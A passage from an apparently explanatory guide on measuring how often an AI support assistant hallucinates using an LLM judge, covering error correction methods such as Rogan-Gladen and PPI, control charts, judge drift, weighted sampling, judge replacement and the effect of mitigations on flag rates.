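| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.7 points | 10% |
| Plain PPI | ±2.1 points | 12.5% |
| PPI++ | ±1.8 points | 14.4% |

Only Rogan-Gladen recovers the current rate. The other methods depend on something that changed with the true rate, such as the precision of the flags or the average gap between the judge and the labellers. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the calibration set's accuracy ranged from 25% to 75% and the test set's stayed at 50%, and this is the main reason they recommend Rogan-Gladen. Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++, but they assume the labelled examples are a random sample from the same population.

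PPI++ is the better choice for a company that can label a fresh random sample for each estimate. Rogan-Gladen is better when the labels are older or contain an unusual share of hallucinations, but the company then needs evidence that the judge has the same error rates in production as on the labeled data.

### Error rates known only within bounds

A company may know only roughly how accurate its judge is, perhaps because it has few labels or relies on tests of a similar feature. The simplest approach is to apply the correction at both extremes. If the judge's sensitivity is between 0.75 and 0.85 and its false-positive rate is between 3% and 7%, a flag rate of 12.5% corresponds to a true rate between 7.1% and 13.2%.

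Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine such bounds with the labels. Their method finds the true rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that make the observed data most probable. The data are the counts of each combination of human label and verdict in the labelled sample, and the numbers of flags and passes in the unlabelled traffic. The method considers only error rates within the bounds, so a few unusual labels can't push the judge's estimated sensitivity to an implausible value. Without the bounds, it has the same large-sample precision as PPI++.

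The bounds can come from outside evidence, but in their experiments Shen and colleagues calculated them from the labels. They first assumed that every error rate was equally likely, updated that assumption with the labelled counts, and kept the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. The bounds therefore narrow as labels are added. On toxic comments and unsafe model responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the other unstratified methods. A stratified version, which grouped responses by the judge's confidence and used separate error rates for each group, reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

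However, wrong bounds can bias the estimate permanently. If a company fixes the judge's false-positive rate at the wrong value, more labels and traffic make the estimate more precise but don't remove the bias, so an unconstrained method eventually does better. The 75% bounds are less rigid, but each will miss the real error rate about a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues' theory also covers only fixed values, not bounds calculated from labels that the method then reuses.

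When hallucinations are rare, it is most important to bound the false-positive rate carefully. At a true rate of 10%, an error in the false-positive rate has nine times the effect of an equal error in sensitivity. If the invented company uses a false-positive rate of 4% instead of 5%, the Rogan-Gladen estimate rises from 10% to 11.2%, while using a sensitivity of 0.81 instead of 0.80 lowers it only to 9.9%.

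A program that confirms some hallucinations can supply a firmer lower bound. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries set for a task, uses mechanical checks to confirm some violations and a judge to assess the remaining runs, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction only to the judge's results. Suppose a program that compares dates and prices with the order record confirms hallucinations in 4% of the support assistant's responses. If the judge flags 9.7% of the rest, the corrected rate for those is 6.25%, and the total is 4% + 0.96 × 6.25% = 10%. The 4% doesn't depend on the judge. The judge's sensitivity and specificity have to be measured on the responses that the program couldn't settle, which may be harder to judge than average.

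### Where correction fails

The correction is unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one, because such a judge flags hallucinated and sound responses at almost the same rate. For the agreeable judge from earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.96, the correction would still give an estimate of 10%. But with the same 100 and 500 labels, the margin would be 8.7 points instead of 2.7. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, the margin would be 42 points.

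Fiedler calls for reporting Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, before trusting any corrected rate. J was only 0.09 and 0.18 for two judges that graded Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The Rogan-Gladen intervals for the model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

Correction can also make an estimate worse when the judge is good but the calibration set is small. With 20 examples labeled hallucinated and 100 labeled sound, the invented company's corrected rate would typically be off by 2.9 points, while the uncorrected flag rate is off by 2.5. The company would still learn from the correction that its data are compatible with a wide range of true rates, but it shouldn't present the corrected figure as an improvement.

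**Negative estimates.** If the judge flagged only 4% of responses in a week, the Rogan-Gladen formula would give a true rate of −1.3%, because the flag rate is below the assumed false-positive rate of 5%. This can happen by chance when hallucinations are rare, or because the judge's specificity has improved or was underestimated on the calibration set. Teams usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but this doesn't show that there were no hallucinations, so the upper end of the interval is more informative. Replacing negative estimates with zero before averaging also makes the average too high.

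**A gate that flags nothing.** The food-ordering gate studied by Zhang and colleagues passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. The correction can't give a positive number when the flag rate is zero, at any specificity. For example, it gives −33% at a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.95. If the gate can't flag these defects at all, its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula becomes 0/0 and only human labels can provide an estimate.

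Zhang and colleagues also show how much the estimated true rate can vary when a gate flags some conversations but its accuracy hasn't been measured properly. If a gate flagged 10% of conversations, sensitivities of 0.18 to 0.22 and specificities of 0.95 to 1 would give true rates from 29% to 56%. They present these figures only as an illustration, because they assumed the specificities and measured sensitivity as the share of recurring problems caught, whereas a flag rate counts conversations. The same mismatch would arise if the invented company measured its judge's accuracy on individual claims and then used the results to correct the flag rate for whole responses.

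**Labels from another feature or period** can make the correction wrong, because the judge's error rates have to be the same in the calibration set and in the traffic. These rates can differ a lot between tasks. In Fiedler's results, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 on Gemma 3's answers to maths questions but only 0.09 on its answers to biology questions. If the invented company used the specificity of 0.98 measured on its summariser, it would correct the assistant's flag rate from 12.5% to 13.5%, which is further from the true rate of 10% than the uncorrected figure.

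The judge's error rates can also change within a feature. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of short sound responses and 8% of long ones, and the two are equally common when the company collects its labels. Customers then start asking more complicated questions, and 80% of responses become long. If the true rate stays at 10% for both lengths, the flag rate rises to 14.1%, and the old correction gives 12.2%. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long responses separately, then averaging the results by how common each length is, which gives 10% again. This only works for differences the company has thought to measure, and each group needs enough labels.

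Changing the judge is easier to deal with. The company can run the new version on the responses people have already labelled and recalculate its sensitivity and specificity. This requires no new human labels if those responses still resemble the company's traffic.

**Responses from the same conversation.** The variance formula assumes that responses are independent, but four answers about the same order are likely to share an error, and the judge is likely to make the same mistake about all four. If each conversation has four responses and the correlation between them is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9. If this increase applies to both the traffic and the labels, the invented company's margin of error rises from 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points.

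Labelling one response from each of many conversations avoids most of the problem of shared errors within a conversation, since the labels account for most of the uncertainty. For the traffic, the company can use a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole conversations at random and recalculates the rate. The spread of the results then includes the effect of shared errors.

### Correction in a study of AI reviewers

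*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses both the Rogan-Gladen correction and a clustered bootstrap to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. The study covers 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, each reviewed by people and by three AI models. Comparing every criticism with those in the other reviews produced 65,704 pairs, too many to label by hand, so GPT-5.4 judged whether the two criticisms in each pair were similar.

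On 164 pairs with human labels, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The table shows the effect of the correction for pairs from different reviewers or different models.

| Pair | Judged similar | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
| Human and AI | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
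| AI and AI | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The correction barely changes the AI reviewers' rate, because this judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out when the rate is about 20%. It lowers the human rate by nearly half. As a result, AI reviewers go from repeating each other about 3.5 times as often as people do to about six times as often. They clearly overlap more either way, but the ratio is very uncertain because the interval for the human rate starts at zero. The specificity estimate is based on three false positives among 94 pairs. That count is compatible with a false-positive rate of 6%, which could account for all the similarity the judge found between human reviewers.

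To calculate the intervals, Kim and colleagues repeated four steps 10,000 times:

1. They drew 82 papers at random, with some papers appearing more than once and others not at all.
2. They pooled the pairs from those papers and calculated the share that the judge had called similar.
3. They drew a new sensitivity and specificity at random, based on the counts in the calibration set.
4. They applied the correction, replacing negative results with zero.

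The interval was the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole papers accounts for the similarity between pairs from the same paper. The third step doesn't account for this in the calibration set, whose 164 pairs came from only 32 papers, so the intervals may still be too narrow.

The calibration set contained 85 pairs of AI criticisms and 79 pairs of one AI and one human criticism, but no pairs of two human criticisms. Kim and colleagues therefore had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for human pairs, which they call "a plausible but untested assumption". The assumption matters because the correction has a large effect on those pairs. The set was also not a random sample. Its dissimilar pairs came from criticisms that experts had singled out as unique, and Kim and colleagues found the similar pairs by matching criticisms by hand. If these were clearer cases than usual,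 the judge's real error rates are higher than the measured ones. Labelling even 100 random human pairs would have tested the judge's specificity on them.

### What to report beside a rate

A corrected rate means little to readers who can't see how the team obtained it. A weekly report for the invented support assistant could contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Flag rate | 12.5% of 10,000 responses, with the judge version |
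| Corrected rate | 10.0%, using Rogan-Gladen |
| 95% interval | 7.2% to 12.7%, including uncertainty from traffic and calibration labels but not labelling errors |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 (80 of 100 responses), interval 0.71 to 0.87 |
| Specificity | 0.95 (475 of 500 responses), interval 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Calibration labels | Drawn from this feature last month, one response per conversation |

The report should include the flag rate so that readers can apply a different correction if better labels arrive later. Which figure should come first depends on the calibration set. *ScopeBench* presents its confirmed violations and the uncorrected total as the main result, and gives the corrected rate as a check on how much judge errors could matter. That order makes sense when the sensitivity and specificity come from a small pilot, as they do there. A company with several hundred recent labels from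 the same feature has good reason to lead with the corrected rate.

The team should also choose its method before it sees the results. Rogan-Gladen, PPI and the uncorrected flag rate can give noticeably different answers on the same data, and the team may be tempted to pick the lowest. Fiedler advises teams with a low J to make a weaker claim instead of looking for an estimator that gives a better number. The company might report that between 2% and 19% of responses contain a hallucination, then spend the next month's budget on labels or a better judge.

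## Tracking one feature's rate over time

Suppose the invented company corrects its help pages and improves its prompt until only 1% of the support assistant's responses contain a hallucination. The judge still has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so it flags 5.75% of responses, and 86% of those flags are false alarms. The company wants to track the flag rate each week to notice when the assistant gets worse. To save money, it judges only 2,000 of the 10,000 weekly responses.

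### Choosing which outputs to judge

The simplest choice is to judge a random sample of each feature's live outputs from the whole week. Judging only the first 2,000 responses would cover Monday's and Tuesday's customers and miss those who write only at the weekend.

Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a software vendor's guide, suggests that judging 5% to 10% of traffic is usually enough to see a trend. But the precision of the measured rate depends on the number of outputs judged, not the percentage. For the support assistant, 5% is 500 responses, which gives a 2-point margin of error. For a feature with 400 outputs a week, 5% is only 20 outputs, so one flagged output changes the rate by 5 points.

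The guide also recommends checking all traffic with code that takes little compute to run, for example to confirm that every number in an answer appears in the supplied documents. The judge then reads every output that fails a check and a sample of the rest. This finds more hallucinations, but the company must weight each judged output to estimate the overall flag rate. In the invented example, 1,000 responses fail a check.

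| | Responses | Judged | Flagged | Responses each one represents | Estimated flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail a check | 1,000 | 1,000 | 125 | 1 | 125 |
| Pass the checks | 9,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 9 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 175 | | 575 |

Without weights, the flag rate would appear to be 8.75% (175 of 2,000). With them, it is 5.75% (575 of 10,000).

Pinterest uses weights like these to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year. The system samples items with more views and higher risk scores more often, has a language model label them, and weights each label by the inverse of the item's chance of selection. In three policy areas, adding the risk score made violations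 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but shouldn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the score in a simulation, the interval widened by up to 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the rate.

Unequal weights usually cost some precision. A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

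For the support assistant, this is 10,000² / 82,000, or about 1,220, so the 2,000 judged responses estimate the overall flag rate about as well as 1,220 random ones would. In Pinterest's simulation, sampling by risk narrowed the interval by 46% because the violations were concentrated among the high-risk items. Most of the support assistant's flags, however, are false alarms, which also occur among low-risk responses.

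The company could use a random sample for its chart and, to find more hallucinations, also have the judge check every response that fails a code check. If all 100 of the week's hallucinated responses fail the code check, the judge will correctly flag about 80 of them, compared with 16 in a random sample of 2,000.

### A separate set of hard cases

Companies can also test an assistant on questions that earlier versions got wrong, as OpenAI did with the user-reported errors described above. The results allow comparisons between models but are not production rates. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. The difference was largest at the fastest settings, where the models reason least.

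A set of past failures can also make an unchanged assistant appear to improve. Suppose the support assistant gets a certain kind of question wrong 30% of the time, at random, and the company saves only the failures. If the company runs the same assistant on those questions again, the error rate will fall from 100% to 30%. The company should run both the old and the new version on the set and compare the results.

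User reports also leave out errors that users don't recognise. If the AI feature wrongly tells a customer that she has 30 days to return her headphones, she has no reason to complain until the company refuses the refund. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Hard cases should go on a separate chart, since adding them to the random sample would raise the flag rate.

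### How many outputs to judge

To estimate a flag rate p within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a company needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

random outputs. A flag rate of 5.75% and a margin of one percentage point require about 2,080. Halving the margin takes four times as many, or about 8,330.

Detecting a change between two weeks is harder because both weeks have sampling error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the change must be at least

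2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n),

which is 2.1 points with 2,000 outputs a week. For this judge, that corresponds to a rise in the true rate from 1% to about 3.75%. The company can therefore measure the flag rate within about one point and still overlook a tripling of hallucinations from one week to the next.

If a judge flags none of n outputs, the 95% upper limit for the flag rate is about 3/n. This rule of three works because the chance of seeing no flags, (1 − p)^n, is about 0.05 when the flag rate p is 3/n. With no flags in 300 outputs, the flag rate is probably below 1%.

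The invented company should be suspicious of that result, because its judge wrongly flags 5% of sound responses. Even if the assistant never hallucinated, the chance of no flags in just 100 responses would be 0.6%, so a disconnected judge would be a more likely explanation. The rule is more useful for human labels. If careful labellers find no hallucinations in 300 random responses, the true rate is probably below 1%. Meta notes that measuring rarely viewed policy violations precisely takes very large samples.

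### A control chart

A control chart plots the weekly flag rate between two limits that sampling variation alone should rarely cross. The company calculates its average flag rate, p, over a period when nothing seemed to change, then sets the limits at

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of outputs judged each week. With a flag rate of 5.75% and 2,000 outputs, the limits are about 4.2% and 7.3%. If nothing changes, about 0.3% of weeks will fall outside them. The company should keep these limits until it has a reason to reset them, because recalculating the average every week would let a slow rise pull the limits up with it.

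The next table gives the expected flag rate after several possible changes.

| Change | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 5.75% |
| The judge's specificity slips | 1% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 7.7% |
| The judge's sensitivity halves | 1% | 0.40 | 0.95 | 5.35% |
| The true rate doubles | 2% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 6.5% |
| The true rate triples | 3% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 7.25% |
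| Hallucinations stop | 0% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 5.0% |

Only the drop in specificity moves the expected flag rate outside the limits. It would trigger an alarm in about three weeks out of four, although the assistant hasn't changed. A tripling of the true rate would trigger an alarm in fewer than half of weeks. Correcting the flag rate with the old specificity doesn't help, because the corrected rate would rise from 1% to 3.6%.

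Even a perfect assistant would have a flag rate of 5.0%, which is inside the limits. A fall below 4.2% therefore suggests a change in the judge, its evidence or the mix of questions, and the company should check those before concluding that the assistant has improved.

To catch smaller changes, the company can also investigate after eight consecutive weeks above the average. If the rate hasn't changed, any given eight weeks will all be above average only about 0.4% of the time.

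The formula for the limits assumes that weekly rates vary only because of sampling. Dobi and colleagues found that, in many policy areas, labelling decisions and changes in topic caused more of the variation in daily rates than sampling did. Judging more outputs doesn't remove that variation. Rates on neighbouring days can also be positively correlated, which makes a weekly average vary more. If the correlation is 0.3 between consecutive days and zero otherwise, the variance of a seven-day average is 1.51 times as large, so the limits should be 23% wider. If past weekly rates varied more than the formula predicts, the company should base its limits on the variation it observed.

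Checking the chart too often also causes false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a monitor that tested for a change after every new score at the 5% significance level. The monitor raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

Li's alternative works like starting with $1 and repeatedly betting that something has changed. If nothing has, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%, however often anyone checks. On the first dataset, Li ran ten such series of bets at once and raised an alarm when any of them reached $100, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. The measured false-alarm rate was 3%. A company that checks its chart once a week can use the ordinary limits, but an automatic alert that runs after every response needs a method like Li's.

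### Small features and many charts

Suppose another of the company's features drafts replies to warranty claims and produces 150 outputs a week. Even if the company judges all of them, a flag rate of 5.75% has a margin of 3.7 points. Combining four weeks reduces the margin to 1.9 points but delays the alarm. If the flag rate doubled to 11.5%, the four-week average would be only 7.2% after the first week.

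Combining features is faster but can hide a problem in one of them. If the company pools ten features with 200 judged outputs each, the limits are again 4.2% and 7.3%. When one feature's flag rate doubles, the pooled rate rises only to 6.3%, which is still within the limits. On that feature's own chart, the upper limit is 10.7%, and the doubled rate crosses it in about six weeks out of ten. Li found the same problem in a simulation where quality fell in only one topic. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected a mild fall at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked topics separately did.

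A compromise is to move each small feature's rate towards the average for similar features:

(flags + k × average rate) / (outputs + k),

where a larger k gives the average more weight. For a feature with 6 flags in 50 outputs, an average of 5.75% and a k of 100, the estimate is 7.8% instead of 12%. This keeps a few chance flags from causing alarm, but it also makes a real problem look smaller. The features should use the same judge and do similar work, or the average means little.

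Separate charts produce more false alarms in total. With 40 charts and three-sigma limits like those above, the company should expect five or six false alarms a year. With limits of two standard errors, it should expect about 95. The rates of small features also cross the upper limit more often than the usual approximation predicts, about twice as often at 200 outputs a week, so the company could wait for a second high week before investigating them, unless the first rise is very large. If the rates of several features that share a judge rise together, the judge is the likely cause.

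### Judges that change under the same name

A judge that runs on a provider's servers can change even if its model name stays the same. In *HALLMARK*, Kim and colleagues tested two Claude models as citation checkers on 5 May 2026 and again on 2 September, using the same prompt, settings and 1,119 citations.

| | False-positive rate, May | False-positive rate, September | Sensitivity, May | Sensitivity, September |
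|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.072 | 0.154 | 0.752 | 0.906 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.127 | 0.161 | 0.781 | 0.916 |

Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged about 37 of the 513 valid citations in May and 79 in September, a difference too large to explain by chance. Sonnet 4.6's increase, from about 65 to 83, could be due to chance, but its sensitivity also rose, by more than chance would explain. In a controlled comparison on the same inputs, only 90% of Opus 4.7's verdicts and 75% of Sonnet 4.6's matched between the two dates.

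Kim and colleagues attribute the changes to the hosted service, since they had changed nothing themselves. They sent requests through OpenRouter, which forwards them to model providers, and used model names that didn't specify a dated version. The results don't show whether the model, its default settings or the serving software changed.

Both judges had higher balanced accuracy in September, so a company might welcome the change and still be misled by its chart. If the hypothetical judge had Opus 4.7's error rates, the flag rate would rise from 7.9% to 16.2% while the true rate stayed at 1%. The two models checked citations from memory, though, and a judge that compares a response with a help page may change less.

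Dobi and colleagues use fixed model versions when they can and regularly retest the judge on examples labelled by experts. Retesting is necessary even with a fixed version, because the content the judge reads can change.

### Changes in traffic

Suppose the judge flags 3% of the assistant's answers about orders and 14% of its answers about refunds. If a quarter of the answers are about refunds and the rest are about orders, the overall flag rate is 5.75%. After the holidays, refunds make up 45% of answers and the overall flag rate rises to 7.95%, which is above the upper limit, although neither group's rate has changed.

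The company can check for this by applying each topic's current rate to the old mix of topics: 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 14% = 5.75%. The adjusted rate has not changed, so there is no sign that the assistant has become worse at either kind of question. The unadjusted rate still matters because, if refund answers really do contain more hallucinations, more customers are now receiving wrong information.

A change in traffic can also affect the judge's accuracy. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested this on German and English e-commerce chatbot conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They ran judges on streams of 500 conversation turns and repeatedly adjusted the judges' prompts to match the human ratings. After turn 214, they abruptly changed the mix of high-rated and low-rated turns.

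In the streams that began with low ratings, one GPT-5.4-nano judge had a median error of 0.37 points on a five-point scale just before the change and 0.66 just after it. After the change, the adjusted prompt was less accurate than the original. By the end of the stream, after further adjustments, the error had fallen to 0.52.

The published results also imply that the original prompt's error fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 at the same change in traffic, so new traffic can make a fixed judge more or less accurate. The experiment used ratings of chatbot behaviour, not hallucination verdicts, and the judges received immediate human feedback, which a company rarely has.

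### Finding the cause of an alarm

When the flag rate crosses a limit, the company can start with the cheapest checks:

1. **Judge stored outputs again.** The company keeps about 1,000 labelled responses with their original evidence and verdicts, then runs the current judge on them. If specificity has slipped from 0.95 to 0.93, the judge will flag about 20 more of every 1,000 sound responses. If 3% of verdicts change at random on any rerun, the total will typically move by only five or six, so a rise of 20 stands out. With 200 responses, the expected rise of four would be hard to distinguish from chance.
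2. **Compare the traffic.** The company compares topics, languages, response lengths and products with those from the stable period, then recalculates the flag rate using the old mix.
3. **Read the logs.** A new prompt version or search index may coincide with the rise, whether or not anyone planned the change. The logs may also reveal missing evidence. In Langfuse, a judge attached to one step of a request receives only the data recorded for that step. If a developer starts recording the retrieved documents under another step, the judge loses its evidence even though customers get the same answers as before.
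4. **Label a fresh sample.** Suppose people label 100 of the new flags. If the judge's specificity has slipped to 0.93, about 10 of those flags will be real hallucinations. If the assistant has become worse and the judge hasn't changed, about 38 will be. The company also needs to label some passed responses, in case the judge's sensitivity has changed.

Li tested the first check by having a judge rescore 200 human-labelled examples, one for every five live items. When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the check detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, after a median of about 500 and 555 items respectively. With only 50 examples and one rescored for every 20 live items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

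Infrequent checks can also lead a company to mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. In a simulation where the judge became harsher, the sparse version of Li's check wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other. The live scores had triggered an alarm long before the stored outputs revealed the change in the judge. The company should therefore finish rejudging its stored outputs before it reverses a change to the assistant.

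The company can use stored outputs to detect changes in the judge itself, but it needs fresh labels to detect when an unchanged judge handles a new kind of question badly. The stored labels also go out of date when the company changes its definition of a hallucination, so someone has to review them periodically.

When an alert fires at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues similarly rerun the labelling on the same items and send experts the violations that most affect the estimate before accepting that the rate has changed. They are especially suspicious of increases, because false positives can easily outnumber real violations when violations are rare.

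Some companies label a sample every week instead of waiting for an alarm. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix does this for short texts that explain why it recommends a title. At least three people rate each of about 300 explanations a week. The sample includes explanations that the judge passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, with extra weight on new titles. Netflix keeps the proportions fixed so that it can compare weeks.

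Kong and colleagues treat the majority rating as the correct answer and score both the judge and each rater against it. They raise an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. This allows for weeks when the examples are hard for everyone, but one erratic rater can lower the threshold considerably. Three raters with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 would set the threshold at 0.80. If the last rater scored 0.70 instead, it would fall to 0.59.

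The judge never triggered an alert during a five-week test, so the results don't show how well the rule detects a real change. Reviewers who read the samples still found recurring faults that the scores didn't reveal, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts.

Kong and colleagues suggest that a sustained fall in the share of first drafts that pass the judge indicates a problem with the model that writes the explanations. A stricter judge would also lower that share, so interpreting the fall requires human labels too.

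### Replacing the judge

Eventually, the company will want a cheaper or more accurate judge, or the provider will retire the old one. Before switching, the company should run both judges on the same responses. Suppose it runs them on 2,000 responses, 20 of which contain a hallucination, and people label every response on which the judges disagree.

| | Responses | Hallucinated | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
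| Both flag | 60 | Not labelled | Not labelled |
| Only the old judge flags | 55 | 3 | 52 |
| Only the new judge flags | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Neither flags | 1,865 | Not labelled | Not labelled |

The old judge flags 115 of the 2,000 responses (5.75%) and the new one flags 80 (4.0%), a difference of 1.75 percentage points. Because both judged the same responses, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.8 points. It would be 1.3 points if each had judged a separate sample of 2,000.

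With 75 labels, the company learns that the new judge raises 37 fewer false alarms and catches two more hallucinations. The first difference is convincing, but the second could easily be chance. To measure either judge's sensitivity and specificity, the company would also have to label some responses on which the judges agree.

If the old judge is no longer available, the company can run the new one on stored outputs and take the old judge's verdicts from its logs. This requires the original evidence, and the outputs should be recent enough to resemble current traffic.

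Joining the two series would make the flag rate appear to fall from 5.75% to 4.0% on the day of the switch. Subtracting 1.75 points from the older figures wouldn't fix this, because the gap between the judges' flag rates depends on the true hallucination rate. The counts above are consistent with the new judge having a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.969.

| True rate | Old judge's flag rate | New judge's flag rate | Difference |
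|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 4.0% | 1.75 points |
| 5% | 8.75% | 7.4% | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 12.5% | 11.8% | 0.7 points |

When the assistant's true rate was 10%, the old judge flagged 12.5% of responses. Subtracting 1.75 points would give 10.75%, but the new judge would have flagged 11.8%.

Kim and colleagues describe how mixing measurements from different dates could have misled them. In May, Opus 4.7 had almost the same false-positive rate on older papers (7.2%) as on recent ones (7.3%). If they had compared its September result for older papers, 15.4%, with the May result for recent ones, the model would have seemed to do much better on recent papers.

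The company should instead end the old line on its chart and start a new one with new limits, labeled with the judge version. At a flag rate of 4.0% and 2,000 outputs a week, the limits are about 2.7% and 5.3%. Running both judges for a few weeks before the switch gives the new line a baseline and shows whether the gap between the judges is stable. Alternatively, the company can run the new judge on stored outputs from earlier months and plot the results as one series, much as Pinterest relabels old content to keep its figures comparable.

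Frequent small edits to the judge cause the same problem. One schedule Kleinkop and colleagues tested could produce seven versions of the prompt within 500 conversation turns. That may keep a judge accurate, but it would leave too few verdicts per version for a useful chart. The invented company could collect its proposed edits and release them together every few months. Kong and colleagues require a person to approve each new rubric and keep the previous one in case they need to restore it.

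## What happens to the flag rate when mitigations are added

At the start, 10% of the invented assistant's 10,000 weekly responses contain a hallucination. The company then adds two mitigations. Better search of the help pages cuts the true rate to 4%, and a program that fills in dates and prices from the order record cuts it to 1%. If the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.95, the weekly figures change as follows.

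| Stage | True rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigations | 10% | 800 | 450 | 12.5% | 64% |
| Better search | 4% | 320 | 480 | 8.0% | 40% |
| Better search and lookups | 1% | 80 | 495 | 5.75% | 14% |

The true rate has fallen by nine-tenths, but the flag rate has fallen by only a little over half.

### The floor set by false positives

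The expected flag rate can't fall below 5%, because the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound responses. The number of false alarms rises slightly as the assistant improves, since there are more sound responses to flag. A third mitigation that removed every remaining hallucination would lower the flag rate only from 5.75% to 5.0%. Most of the remaining flags are false alarms, so a manager who sees the flag rate level off might wrongly conclude that new mitigations have stopped working.

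Correcting the flag rate for the judge's errors gives the right answer, 1%, but with a wide margin. With the calibration set of 100 hallucinated and 500 sound responses, the usual interval formula gives a margin of about 2.6 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.6%. About 94% of the variance comes from uncertainty in specificity, and the company would need about 5,100 labelled sound responses to reduce the margin to one point. It would get a more precise estimate by labelling 600 random current responses and ignoring the judge. If six of them contained a hallucination, the interval would run from 0.5% to 2.2%.

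The company can measure the change in the true hallucination rate between two stages more precisely than the rate at either stage. The estimated fall in the true rate is the fall in the flag rate divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so for the second mitigation it is 2.25 / 0.75, or 3 points. The margin of error is only about one point, because any error in the estimated specificity affects both stages equally and cancels out. This works only if the mitigation leaves the judge's error rates unchanged.

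### Precision when hallucinations are rare

A convenient way to see how precision depends on the true rate is to write both as odds:

odds that a flag is correct = odds that a response is hallucinated × sensitivity / false-positive rate.

For the invented judge, the last ratio is 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. At a true rate of 10%, the odds of a hallucination are 1 to 9, so the odds that a flag is correct are 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. At a true rate of 1%, the odds that a flag is correct are 16 to 99, a probability of 14%. To keep precision at 64% with the same sensitivity, the company would have to cut the judge's false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.45%.

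Kim and colleagues calculated how precise their citation checkers would be if 2% of citations were bad, a rate they consider realistic for conference submissions. Among the checkers they hadn't developed alongside the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision, about 16%. GPT-5.1 catches far more of the bad citations, but its precision was 4.0%, so 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms. Even the program with the lowest false-positive rate, which only looks up identifiers, had a precision of only 9.4% because it catches so few bad citations.

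The 2% is a rough guess, since audits have mostly counted affected papers rather than bad citations. At 5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision would be 33% and GPT-5.1's would be 9.7%. The ranking would stay the same because it depends only on the ratio of each model's sensitivity to its false-positive rate.

A judge with low precision can still be useful. At the last stage of the example, a reviewer has to read roughly seven flagged responses to find one hallucination, up from fewer than two at the start. That may still be worthwhile if a wrong refund deadline leads to an expensive dispute. Low precision is a bigger problem when the judge blocks the responses it flags, because at this stage it would withhold 495 sound responses to stop 80 hallucinated ones.

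### When the remaining errors are harder to see

So far the judge has missed one in five hallucinated responses at every stage. In practice, a mitigation may first remove the blatant errors, which a judge catches most often.

Suppose 700 of the original 1,000 hallucinated responses contain a blatant error and 300 a subtle one, and the judge flags 92% of the blatant cases and 52% of the subtle ones. Its overall sensitivity is then 0.80. If better search removes 600 of the blatant cases, the judge will flag 248 of the remaining 400, and its sensitivity will drop to 0.62. The flag rate will be 7.3%, instead of the 8.0% it would have been had sensitivity stayed at 0.80, and the old correction will estimate the true rate at 3.0% when it is actually 4%.

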